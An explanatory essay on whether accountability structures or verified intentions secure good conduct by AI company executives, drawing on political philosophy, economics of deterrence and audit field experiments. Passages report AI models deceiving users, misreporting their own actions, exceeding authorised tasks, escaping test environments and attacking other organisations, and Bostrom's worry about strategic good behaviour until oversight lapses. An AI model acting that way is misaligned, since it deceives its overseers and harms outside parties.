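# Accountability or verified intentions: what secures good conduct by AI developers

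## Two ways to secure good conduct

People who build advanced AI make decisions that can harm everyone else, such as whether to release a model or how closely to watch it during tests. There are two broad ways to get public-spirited conduct from them, meaning conduct that benefits the public when they would gain by acting otherwise, whatever their motive. One is accountability, in which somebody watches what they do, asks them to explain it and can penalize them for misconduct. The other is to check people's values before putting them in charge. Political writers were already arguing about the right mix of the two in the eighteenth century.

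OpenAI's decision about its GPT-6.1 Astra model shows the difference. In September 2026 the company, which makes ChatGPT, was a few weeks from launching the model when internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

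Suppose such a decision is up to one chief executive, who has the test results and stands to make a lot of money from an October launch.

Under an accountability structure, the safety team also sends its results to the board. The chief executive has to tell the board why the launch should go ahead, and the board can block it, or dismiss the chief executive if it later finds that somebody hid the results. A court or regulator might add a fine. None of this requires anyone to know what sort of person the chief executive is. A cynic who cares only about money, and who expects the board to find out, will hold the model back because launching would lose them more money than waiting. But the cynic will launch if the safety team can't reach the board, or if the board wants the October revenue just as badly.

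Knowing the chief executive's values can give assurance earlier, before the board has to step in. If the people who made the appointment had good evidence that this person puts the public first, perhaps a record of giving up large sums to keep a promise, they could expect the model to stay unreleased even if the board never heard about the warning. They could also expect the same care in the hundreds of smaller decisions that no board ever reviews. Such evidence is hard to get. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The statement may well be sincere, but a company with no such plans could say the same. Researchers and employees who know what releasing these models would involve told Mills they fear that executives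 will choose profits over safety, so even people close to the decisions are unsure of the executives' values.

One good decision does not establish a developer's intentions either. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. Within months, the same company dismissed one safety warning and acted on another. Its executives may have had a change of heart, but it is at least as plausible that they were responding to the heavy public scrutiny they faced by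 September. An outsider cannot tell which, and an accountability structure that works well makes this harder, because it leads both well-meaning and self-interested executives to shelve the model.

### Principals, agents and what can go wrong between them

Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it and knows more about it. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer can't see how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained. The agent wants the fee and won't be living in the house, so has reason to do less than the buyer would like. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and a standard remedy is to pay managers in company stock so that they gain when shareholders do.

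Whether stock pay helps depends on who the principal is. It helps if the principal is the shareholders, but if it is the public, stock pay gives the chief executive in the release case one more reason to launch.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences for them. The OpenAI executives explained themselves to the two employees, but this was not accountability because the employees could not impose any consequences. A sanction is a penalty imposed for misconduct, such as dismissal, a fine, lost pay or a blocked release. California was seeking one when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of "safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There is no sanction until a court or a settlement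 imposes a penalty, though the prospect of one may already affect what people do.

Selection means securing good conduct by choosing, keeping or attracting people with suitable motives. It can rest on very little evidence, such as a good interview or a reputation among friends. Verified intentions are aims and values supported by evidence that a person with bad aims could not easily fake. Most selection in practice relies on much weaker evidence than this.

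People often confuse good intentions, competence and good conduct, but the release case shows that they are distinct. A chief executive who sincerely wants to protect the public may misread the test results and launch a model that the cynic would rightly hold back out of fear of the board. Mills's sources questioned executives' motives, fearing that they would choose profit. Several employees also questioned their knowledge and judgement, saying that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. A threat of dismissal is a poor remedy for this second problem, because it might make an executive read the reports more carefully but cannot supply an understanding that the executive lacks.

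In *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines far more capable than people, Bostrom (2014) imagines a billionaire who puts her fortune into a charitable foundation. To shape the foundation's goals, she writes its purpose into its founding documents and appoints a board that shares her cause. Bostrom points out that even if these steps fail, the foundation would still have reason to obey the law, because the authorities could fine it or shut it down, and to offer its staff acceptable pay. The same applies to an AI company whose charter names the benefit of humanity as its purpose. The charter is evidence of the intentions the founders wanted on record, but it does not show what the current chief executive wants, and it constrains that person only if somebody can enforce it.

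### Hume's knaves and Madison's precautions

The philosopher David Hume gave the argument for structure its best-known form. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorsed political writers' maxim that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" with no aim beyond private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest makes him serve the public. These writers reasoned that people who can rely only on their rulers' good will have "no security at all". According to the National Constitution Center's edition of the essay, Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim directly from Hume.

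Hume held that politics should suppose every man a knave, but he found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained this by how people behave in groups. A man acting for himself cares about his honour. In a party, he can count on his own side to approve of whatever serves it, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else's complaints. Voting makes this worse because an assembly follows its majority. If self-interest moves the majority, the whole body acts as though it had no honest member. The argument applies fairly easily to a company's management. A firm could employ many conscientious researchers and still launch a model that many of them, deciding alone, would have held back.

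Hume's own example only partly fits his maxim. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money, and he thought it could have stripped the crown of its powers one by one. It didn't, because most members would have lost by it. The crown had offices to hand out, and with these and the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house" it won the votes it needed to survive. So the arrangement Hume admired depended on some members' honesty as well as on self-interest. He also saw that it is hard to set the right limits on power held by one person, because kings and ministers differ in ambition and ability, and the same powers may be too great for one and too small for another. An AI company with a dominant chief executive looks more like the crown than the Commons in this respect, so character makes a large difference there, even though the maxim is to ignore it.

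James Madison took up the problem in 1788, in two newspaper essays defending the proposed Constitution of the United States. (Some editions print "Hamilton or Madison" above both; the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51* and a university edition of *The Federalist Papers* credit Madison.) In *The Federalist 51* he calls dependence on the people the primary control on a government, but adds that experience has taught "the necessity of auxiliary precautions". Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not control their pay. He also writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", because officials need a personal motive to resist encroachment as well as the legal means.

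Madison thought that this use of rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives" could be found in private as well as public affairs, so he would probably not have objected to applying it to a company. A safety committee whose members the chief executive appoints, pays and can remove fails every part of his test. He made an exception for judges, because their work demands unusual qualifications. He would choose whatever method of appointment best secures those qualifications, and trust permanent tenure to make the judges independent of whoever appointed them.

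The other essay, *Federalist No. 57*, starts from the opposite end. The aim of a constitution, Madison writes there, is first to obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then to take the most effective precautions "for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. He lists five things that should keep members of the House of Representatives faithful:

- Voters will have picked them for qualities that deserve trust.
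- They will feel some gratitude to the people who honoured them.
- Their pride and vanity will attach them to a system that gives them distinction.
- They must face frequent elections.
- They and their friends must live under the laws they pass.

He says that the others would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections, and he concedes that even all five might fail.

Madison asks for both methods, and quoting only his line about ambition leaves one of them out. Elections are unusual because they both choose people and hold them accountable, a combination that the political scientist James Fearon later modelled. The public did not choose the chief executive of an AI company and cannot vote that person out. The last item on the list partly applies, since a developer who releases a dangerous model is exposed to the danger too, but the developer also receives a share of the profits that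 the rest of the public does not.

A modern version of the dispute appears in *Selective, Corrective, Structural*, a reference post on the forum LessWrong. It separates selective methods, which admit only the right sort of people, from structural ones, which are meant to work given how people can be expected to behave. In the comments, the post's author argues that structure can never be enough on its own. Rigid rules constrain the people who made them, and flexible rules invite corruption. Someone trustworthy also has to design the rules and decide what they mean, so the problem of selection returns. A commenter replied that most failures in organisations come from poor coordination, lost information and jobs that nobody noticed were vacant, none of which better people would fix, and that good structures can make up for bad selection far more than good selection can make up for bad structures.

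Both have a point, and they are partly talking about different failures. The commenter is right that a warning can get lost even in a company where everyone has good intentions. The author's argument applies to deliberate misconduct by the people who control the structure, which is the harder case for an AI company whose chief executive can rewrite the safety policy.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

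Bostrom splits the task of controlling advanced AI into two principal–agent problems. The first is between humans. A sponsor, who could be anyone from one person to all of humanity, wants a project's scientists and programmers to act in the sponsor's interest. This problem arises mainly while the project is developing the system. In the second, the project wants the system it has built to serve the project's interests. This problem arises mainly once the system is running, and Bostrom thinks it needs new techniques. Observing the system's behavior during development isn't enough, because a system capable of strategic planning could behave well until it no longer had to.

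Accountability and knowledge of developers' values both bear on the human problem of how developers behave. A company could solve that problem completely and still build a machine it cannot control. The release case involves both problems. The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its users and exceeded its authority, and people at the company then decided what to do with the results.

Bostrom writes of the human problem that "Standard management techniques apply", though he does not claim that they solve it. To reduce the risk that a disloyal employee sabotages the project, he suggests careful background checks on key staff, good version control (software that records every change to the code), and intensive oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. Like Madison, he combines selection with monitoring. He warns that these safeguards require more staff, complicate hiring,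 hinder creativity and stifle independent thought, all of which could slow a project down. Projects that have tight budgets, or that believe they are in a close winner-takes-all race, may therefore skimp on them, and he allows that the result could be catastrophic.

Bostrom's example is an employee who betrays the sponsor. The chief executive who launches despite a warning may be loyal to the investors but harms the public. Background checks and version control run by the chief executive's own company offer no protection against that, so the public would need monitors who answer to somebody else.

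### Which acts, and by whom

The economist Robin Hanson holds a very strong version of the structural view. He argues that people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, and hardly at all because they are sure the neighbours share their values. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide, relates that he was discussing how to live alongside AI systems. His claim seems right about neighbours, but less obviously right about someone who runs an AI company. A neighbour usually has about as much power as anyone else in the street, and can do only limited damage before the police arrive. Bostrom argues that legal and economic sanctions depend on a balance of power, so they cannot restrain an agent that has already gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. He was writing about AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to people.

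How well accountability works depends on what is being done and who is doing it. A public launch is a single, visible event that a board can block. Using a powerful model inside the company is much harder to see from outside, and Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A rule about releases would not cover that use. A junior engineer who wants to hide a bad test result has to get it past colleagues and managers, while a chief executive may be able to tell those colleagues to stop testing.

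Hume's knave gives people a way to test for which acts, and in which positions, a structure produces good conduct even from someone with bad aims. They choose a particular act and a particular position in the company, and assume that whoever holds the position has bad aims. They then vary who can see the act, who can stop it and what consequences the person faces afterwards, and observe what the person does. If the person behaves well, nobody needed to know about the bad aims to secure good conduct.

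## How monitoring and sanctions change conduct

For accountability to make a self-interested person behave well, there must be a rule and a record of what the person did. Somebody must notice a possible breach in the record, somebody with authority must judge that it was a breach, and a penalty must follow. The person must also expect all this when deciding how to act, because an unexpected penalty cannot influence the decision.

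A company's policy might forbid its chief executive from launching a model while a serious test failure remains unresolved. A policy that asked only for "responsible" launches would be useless, because the chief executive could describe any launch that way. But even a precise policy doesn't help if nobody ran the test or kept the results, which is close to what the two OpenAI employees complained about. The results may also exist but never reach the board. A board that does read them may be unable to tell a cover-up from an honest misreading of an ambiguous test. Directors who are sure it was a cover-up may still keep the chief executive if a dismissal would scare off investors.

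People can underestimate or overestimate how likely a board is to punish misconduct. A newcomer will not fear a strict board that has no record of being strict. A board that once dismissed somebody may deter people for years after it has stopped reading the reports.

The chance of a penalty is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that when a chief executive hides a test failure, some record of it survives 80% of the time, somebody finds that record half the time, the board judges half the cases it hears about to be misconduct, and it penalises half of those. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If any of the four numbers is zero, the chance of a penalty is zero. Perfect record-keeping would raise the chance only to 12.5%, whereas a board that penalised everything it judged to be misconduct would raise it to 20%.

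### When misconduct does not pay

The standard way to combine the chance of a penalty with its size comes from the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, people with ordinary motives can become offenders because their costs and benefits differ from other people's.

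Write Y for what the offender gains, p for the probability of conviction, and f for the punishment, converted into money. The offender's expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U(x) is how much the person values ending up with x. For somebody who cares only about the average amount of money, the expected gain is Y − pf. So misconduct does not pay when

p × f > Y.

If hiding a test result is worth 1 million to an executive and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the penalty has to be above 10 million to deter them. (This assumes the executive keeps the gain and then pays the penalty, so the penalty includes any of the gain that a court takes back.) If the most anyone can take from the executive is 5 million, the chance of a penalty has to be above 20%. If the gain is 6 million, even a certain penalty of 5 million will not deter the executive.

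Becker also considered whether it is better to make penalties more likely or more severe. A 10% rise in the probability of a penalty has the same effect on the average outcome as a 10% rise in its size, but the two change the risk differently. People who dislike risk respond more to severity, and people who enjoy it respond more to likelihood. Judges commonly held that certainty of detection matters more, which Becker took to imply that offenders like risk. He cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found the same pattern. Another explanation could be that offenders give little thought to a sentence they don't expect to serve. In an AI company the choice may hardly arise, because an executive has only so much to lose, and once penalties reach that limit, only their likelihood can be increased.

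Becker's formula for the number of offences also includes a catch-all term for everything else that affects a person's choices, including willingness to break the law. He therefore left room for character but treated it as separate from p and f. If heavy monitoring made people less willing to behave well of their own accord, which economists call crowding out, the condition would overstate what monitoring achieves.

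### Certain audits and uncertain penalties

In an experiment in Indonesia, officials knew they would be audited but not whether they would be penalised. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for the work from a national programme, more than the village government's usual annual budget. The state audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen by randomly selecting whole subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly inspect the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at an open village meeting.

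Corrupt officials don't report what they steal, so Olken had to estimate it. His engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to work out how much material it contained, and his team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They also built four short test roads, where they knew nothing had been stolen, to measure how much sand and rock is lost in ordinary construction. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

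About 27.7% of the claimed spending on roads was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. This gap of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 points under one adjustment for differences between areas. The evidence is firmer when Olken includes culverts, retaining walls and other small works built with the roads, because the gap is then about nine points whichever adjustment he uses.

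Deterrence explains this better than anything the auditors did once they arrived. They visited one village in each subdistrict during construction and the others only afterwards, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. His engineers had also finished measuring before the final audits took place, so officials in most villages were responding to a visit that had not yet happened. The villages had not simply found better builders, who would also have improved the cheap aspects of quality, such as how well the road was compacted. These did not change.

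Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because p in the formula was much lower than the 100% chance of an audit. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, for example, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. Olken's estimates suggest that the audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from exposure. Missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages.

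Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. This sharply reduced the theft of wages but had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost. He thinks workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to question the spending on materials. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the completed forms were more favourable, probably because the heads had given them to their supporters.

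A company that relies on its staff to notice misconduct will probably miss some of it. Employees may complain readily about their own pay or workload but be less likely to raise a risk to the general public. If managers decide whose opinion to ask, they can choose people who will approve.

### What the auditors did not check

The auditors in Java did not look at who got jobs on the road. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Only 30% of households overall had such work, so these differences are large. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he does not consider the question settled. Officials who feared an audit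 may instead have hired people they could trust to work hard.

If it was favouritism, it fits a theory that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In their theory, an agent has several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them much better than others. The agent has limited time and energy, so effort on one task makes effort on another harder. A strong reward for the easily measured task will then draw effort away from the rest. To get two tasks done, the principal has to make an extra hour on either one equally worthwhile to the agent. If the principal has no good way to reward one of them, it may be best to weaken the reward for the other, or even pay a flat salary.

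Suppose a team leader at an AI company works 50 hours a week on a flat salary, spending 35 of them getting a model ready to launch and 15 looking for dangerous behaviour that the standard tests might miss. The company then offers a large bonus for shipping by 1 October. A shipping date is easy to check, but caution is much harder to measure, because a team that finds no problems may have built a safe model or may not have looked very hard. Every hour the leader spends looking now puts the bonus at risk, so the leader cuts those 15 hours to five. The model ships on time, and the bonus appears to have worked.

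Adding a bonus for each completed safety test might make this worse, since the leader could run many easy tests and skip the difficult ones. The company could instead drop the shipping bonus, or give the search for problems to a separate team whose pay does not depend on the date. Holmström and Milgrom also favoured dividing jobs so that easily measured tasks don't compete with tasks that are hard to measure. But a flat salary works only if the leader is willing to do a reasonable amount of careful work without extra pay, so it relies on the motives that accountability was supposed to make unnecessary.

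Penalties can distort effort in the same way as bonuses. A manager who gets into trouble for every late launch, but rarely for a careless one, will learn to put speed ahead of care.

### Random audits in Brazil

Officials in Java knew that auditors were coming, but Brazilian mayors did not know whether they would be audited, because since 2003 the federal government has held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each chosen municipality for a week or two to check how it spent its federal money, then publishes the report and passes it to prosecutors and the police. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

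*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that the lottery had already selected for an audit with others that were having their first. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection. Corruption, measured by the number of irregularities that auditors classed as moderate or severe, such as contracts awarded to the wrong firm, was 8% lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. Mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, was no lower.

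Mayors could not be sure of their chance of an audit, because the number of lotteries varied between one and seven a year, partly with the federal budget. They had to judge the risk from whether they and their neighbours were audited. Where local media could spread the news, one extra audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. Avis and colleagues repeat a story from an activist's blog about federal police arresting a mayor in 2010 after an audit. According to the blog, when the radio announced the arrest, people saw the mayor of a nearby town leaving in a small plane.

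Brazilian voters could also have produced the 8% fall by removing offenders, because they do punish mayors exposed by an audit. To separate the explanations, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave and fitted it to the data. They attribute 72% of the fall to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and find less support for the idea that voters replaced bad mayors with better ones. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less secure than the 8%, which comes from a lottery. Other evidence also supports the legal explanation. An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. The number of mayors convicted of misconduct, who lose the right to run for office for at least five years, rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009.

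By the same model's estimates, making legal penalties for mayors 10% more severe would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% higher chance of an audit would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who could still lose an election, and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not run again.

Other research suggests limits to this success. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had worn off by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazilian politicians, by contrast, cannot anticipate random audits. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim examined the Brazilian programme's effect on the bureaucrats who work under the mayors. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them,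 because corrupt bureaucrats also face potentially severe legal sanctions. Audits that deter mayors may do little to deter their subordinates, who perhaps doubt that they will be punished. An AI company's board could easily have the reverse problem if its checks catch junior staff but never reach the chief executive.

### Keeping the checkers honest

If auditors take bribes, more audits may simply move stolen money from one official to another. Olken checked for this by comparing the auditors' work with that of his own engineers. Villages that the auditors rated higher for administration had less money missing, so the auditors could not have been wholly corrupt. Brazil recruits its auditors by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams.

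Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested monitoring enforcers and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them a lot. Suppose an inspector earns 20,000 a year above the market rate and has ten years left to work. Ignoring interest, dismissal would cost the inspector 200,000. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, a bribe has to be worth more than 50,000 to be tempting. Without monitoring, the chance is zero, so the extra pay has no deterrent effect.

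This threat weakens as the inspector approaches retirement and has fewer well-paid years to lose. The extra pay is also expensive. Becker and Stigler proposed solving both problems by charging recruits an entrance fee, which works as a bond. Honest recruits would get their money back through higher salaries and a pension, while dishonest ones would forfeit whatever had not yet been repaid. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory to the pensions of state and local police in the United States.

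An AI company could do something similar by holding back part of an executive's pay for ten years and cancelling it if the executive turned out to have hidden a test result. If the company held that pay as stock, however, a reckless launch that raised the share price would also make the withheld pay worth more.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed auditors' pay, assignment and supervision together. Factories there with high pollution potential must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Normally the factory chose and paid the auditor, so it could hire someone known for leniency, and the fees suggest that many did. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

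The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licence, and it could close a factory or cut off its electricity. But nobody could rely on the audit reports, so the regulator made little use of them, and the system did little despite its strict rules and severe penalties.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

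- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard, often placing them just below the limit. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors were more truthful about the factories in the new scheme, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is a fairly clear case of what Hume recommended,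 since the auditors' conduct changed with the arrangement while their characters stayed the same.

Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. These factories had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The most likely explanation is that better reporting made the existing penalties credible, which then deterred the factories from polluting.

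The researchers introduced the changes together, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay would achieve little without the repeat visits, because factories could still bribe the auditor. Repeat visits would be a weak incentive if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, much as Becker and Stigler would have expected. The practice of factories choosing and paying their own auditors has parallels in AI, where a developer may pay the outside evaluators of its models.

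### Harm that a penalty cannot undo

Stealing gravel, padding contracts and polluting the air with factory smoke are common offences, and each instance does limited damage. Officials can repay money, and a village can resurface its road. Deterrence can fail many times in such cases and still do a lot of good. Becker would not have tried to prevent every offence, because beyond some point detection and punishment cost more than the harm they prevent.

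Some of the harm that AI developers could cause is hard to deter with penalties after the fact, because it is unlikely but too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a chief executive would gain 50 million by launching a model early, the launch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the law imposes a penalty only if the disaster happens. Even if conviction is then certain, the penalty has to be above 50 billion to deter the launch. If the executive is worth 500 million, a court could take no more than that, so the expected penalty is only 500,000, or 1% of the gain. If the disaster would cost the world a trillion, the expected harm is 1 billion, 20 times the executive's gain. Suing the company as well would help only up to the limit of its assets and insurance.

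After the worst disasters, collecting the money would not bring anyone back. There might also be no working court to collect it, or none strong enough to act against someone with the decisive advantage Bostrom described. The executive might die in the disaster too, but that is a weak reason for caution if they are confident it won't happen.

People also find it harder to judge a risk accurately when the bad outcome is rare. Brazilian mayors could learn from an arrest in the next town. But an executive who takes a one in 1,000 risk ten times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and may well conclude that the people who warned against it were too nervous.

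A better approach is to penalise the dangerous conduct, whether or not harm follows. If the same executive faced a 50% chance of a penalty for launching with an unresolved test failure, the penalty would have to exceed 100 million to deter the launch, and a court could collect that from someone worth 500 million. Becker's reasoning also supports spending far more on detection here than on protecting gravel. But as in Java, checks on procedure mostly find procedural faults. A developer could complete every required test and keep excellent records without looking hard for the failure that matters.

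When harm is irreversible, the power to stop an act beforehand is more useful than the power to punish it. A board that can block a launch doesn't need to rely on the threat of punishment, provided it sees honest test results in time and is willing to act on them. It may also need to step in well before the launch, since OpenAI's models attacked other organisations while the company was still testing them.

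## Selecting people with good motives

A board that can block a launch will do so only if its members want to. The same is true of any body that supervises the board, and nobody supervises the last body in the chain. The motives of the people at the top therefore matter even in a company with strict rules. The power to dismiss them may help, since it can punish a bad leader and make room for a better one, but these two uses can conflict.

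### Fearon's model of removal

Fearon (2012) worked out why in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999. His examples of accountability include chief executives answering to boards and boards answering to stockholders, a chain that does not include the public.

His model has two terms of office and two types of politician. Good politicians want what the voters want, while opportunists like being in office but would rather do something else with it, such as help their friends. Voters cannot tell the two apart. At the end of the first term they see how things turned out, which depends partly on what the politician did and partly on luck. They then either keep the politician for a second and final term or take a new one from the same pool.

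It is easiest to work backwards. In the second term an opportunist has no election to worry about, so voters get good conduct only if they have a good politician. All that matters to them at the election is whether the incumbent is more likely to be good than a newcomer. Let π be the share of good politicians in the pool, g the chance that a good politician would produce the result voters have just seen, and b the chance that an opportunist would. The chance that the incumbent is good is then

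πg / (πg + (1 − π)b),

which is above π whenever g is above b. So voters should keep an incumbent whose results are more typical of good politicians than of opportunists.

Opportunists can work this out too. Bad conduct in the first term makes a bad result more likely, and they lose the second term if the result is bad. If they value office enough, they will behave fairly well at first. In *Voting*, a lecture on a similar model, Olken (2012) describes such a politician as "fooling" the electorate.

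In this model, the threat of removal gets less effort out of opportunists when some politicians are good. If every politician were an opportunist, voters would have no reason to prefer either the incumbent or a newcomer, so they could stick to whatever standard got the most effort out of people in office. Once the pool contains some good politicians, voters want to keep anyone who is probably good, so they can no longer credibly threaten to enforce that standard. Suppose a board scores its chief executive's safety record out of ten, and would get the most careful work by dismissing anyone who scored below eight. If a seven is still more common among well-meaning executives than among opportunists, the board will want to keep an executive who scores seven, and an opportunist who expects this will aim for seven.

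Who keeps their position also depends on what the principal wants to see. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, point out that accountability lets the public screen and discipline officials, but may also lead them to pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. If a board mainly wants growth, executives will pander to that, and the board will keep those who are best at delivering it.

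### What good conduct under control reveals

The better audits and penalties work, the less a principal learns about anybody's motives. Suppose a board starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new executive is a good type, meaning someone who would act well without pressure. Under strict monitoring, both good and bad types perform well 90% of the time. A good performance is therefore equally likely from either type, so after seeing one, the board still has a 50% chance of having a good executive. Ten good performances in a row would also leave the chance at 50%.

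Now suppose the board watches only loosely. Good types still perform well 90% of the time, but bad types do so only 30% of the time. One good performance raises the chance of a good type to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Three in a row would raise it to about 96%. A single bad performance would lower it from 50% to 12.5%.

So good conduct under control is weak evidence of how someone will act without it. Suppose the board promotes the executive to a job that nobody can monitor closely. If the executive behaved well under strict monitoring, the board should expect good conduct in the new job 60% of the time, the same as for a stranger. If the monitoring was loose, the board should expect it 75% of the time. A clean record from a heavily audited post could therefore be weaker evidence than a shorter record from a post with more freedom, provided somebody later found out how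 the person used that freedom.

While a board monitors loosely to learn an executive's motives, the executive performs well only 60% of the time, compared with 90% under strict monitoring. That drop may be acceptable for decisions about travel budgets, but hardly for decisions about releasing a dangerous model. An opportunist who suspects a test will also behave as if the monitoring were strict, and the board will then learn nothing.

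Accountability does not always hide what people are like. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, studied politicians who differ in ability rather than motives, and who do not know their own ability. Voters see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. Stronger accountability makes all the politicians work harder. Voters then learn more about ability if the extra effort widens the gap in results between able and less able politicians, and less if it narrows the gap.

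Ashworth and colleagues give monitoring a bureaucracy as one example of a narrowing gap. An able politician has a good relationship with the officials and gets decent work from them anyway, so extra monitoring helps the less able politician more. If hard work raised the able politician's results from 6 to 9 and the other's from 2 to 8, the gap would shrink from four points to one, and luck could easily hide it. An ambitious reform widens the gap, because an able politician can get the officials to put the plan into practice. Ashworth and colleagues show that when the gap narrows, stronger accountability can leave voters worse off, because they get more effort now but choose worse politicians for the future. When the gap widens, stronger accountability gets them both more effort and better politicians.

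Accountability usually makes it harder to tell people with good motives from people with bad ones. A penalty for hiding test results, for example, is meant to make a dishonest executive report what an honest one would have reported anyway. But a demanding safety review could make it easier to tell which executives understand the risks, even while it makes honest and dishonest ones look alike.

### Where performance is hard to measure

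Penalties and bonuses depend on measurement, so the case for relying on motives is stronger where measurement is poor. The political economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin made a general version of this case in *Economizing on Virtue* (1995). Institutions can economise on virtue by putting it where it does the most good, as well as by needing as little of it as possible, which is what writers in Hume's tradition took the phrase to mean. This assumes that people differ in virtue and that institutions can sort them, at least roughly. An AI company that followed the advice would care most about virtue in the few posts where one person's unobserved judgement could do great harm, and rely on ordinary checks elsewhere.

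The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explained in 2005 how such sorting could happen in a labour market. As Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) summarise the theory in *Misaligned agents*, there are two kinds of mission. Some workers care about one kind, some care about the other, and the rest care only about money. Employers can't observe how hard someone works. They can pay a bonus for success but can't fine a worker for failure. Workers who believe in their employer's mission get some satisfaction from success, so they need a smaller bonus.

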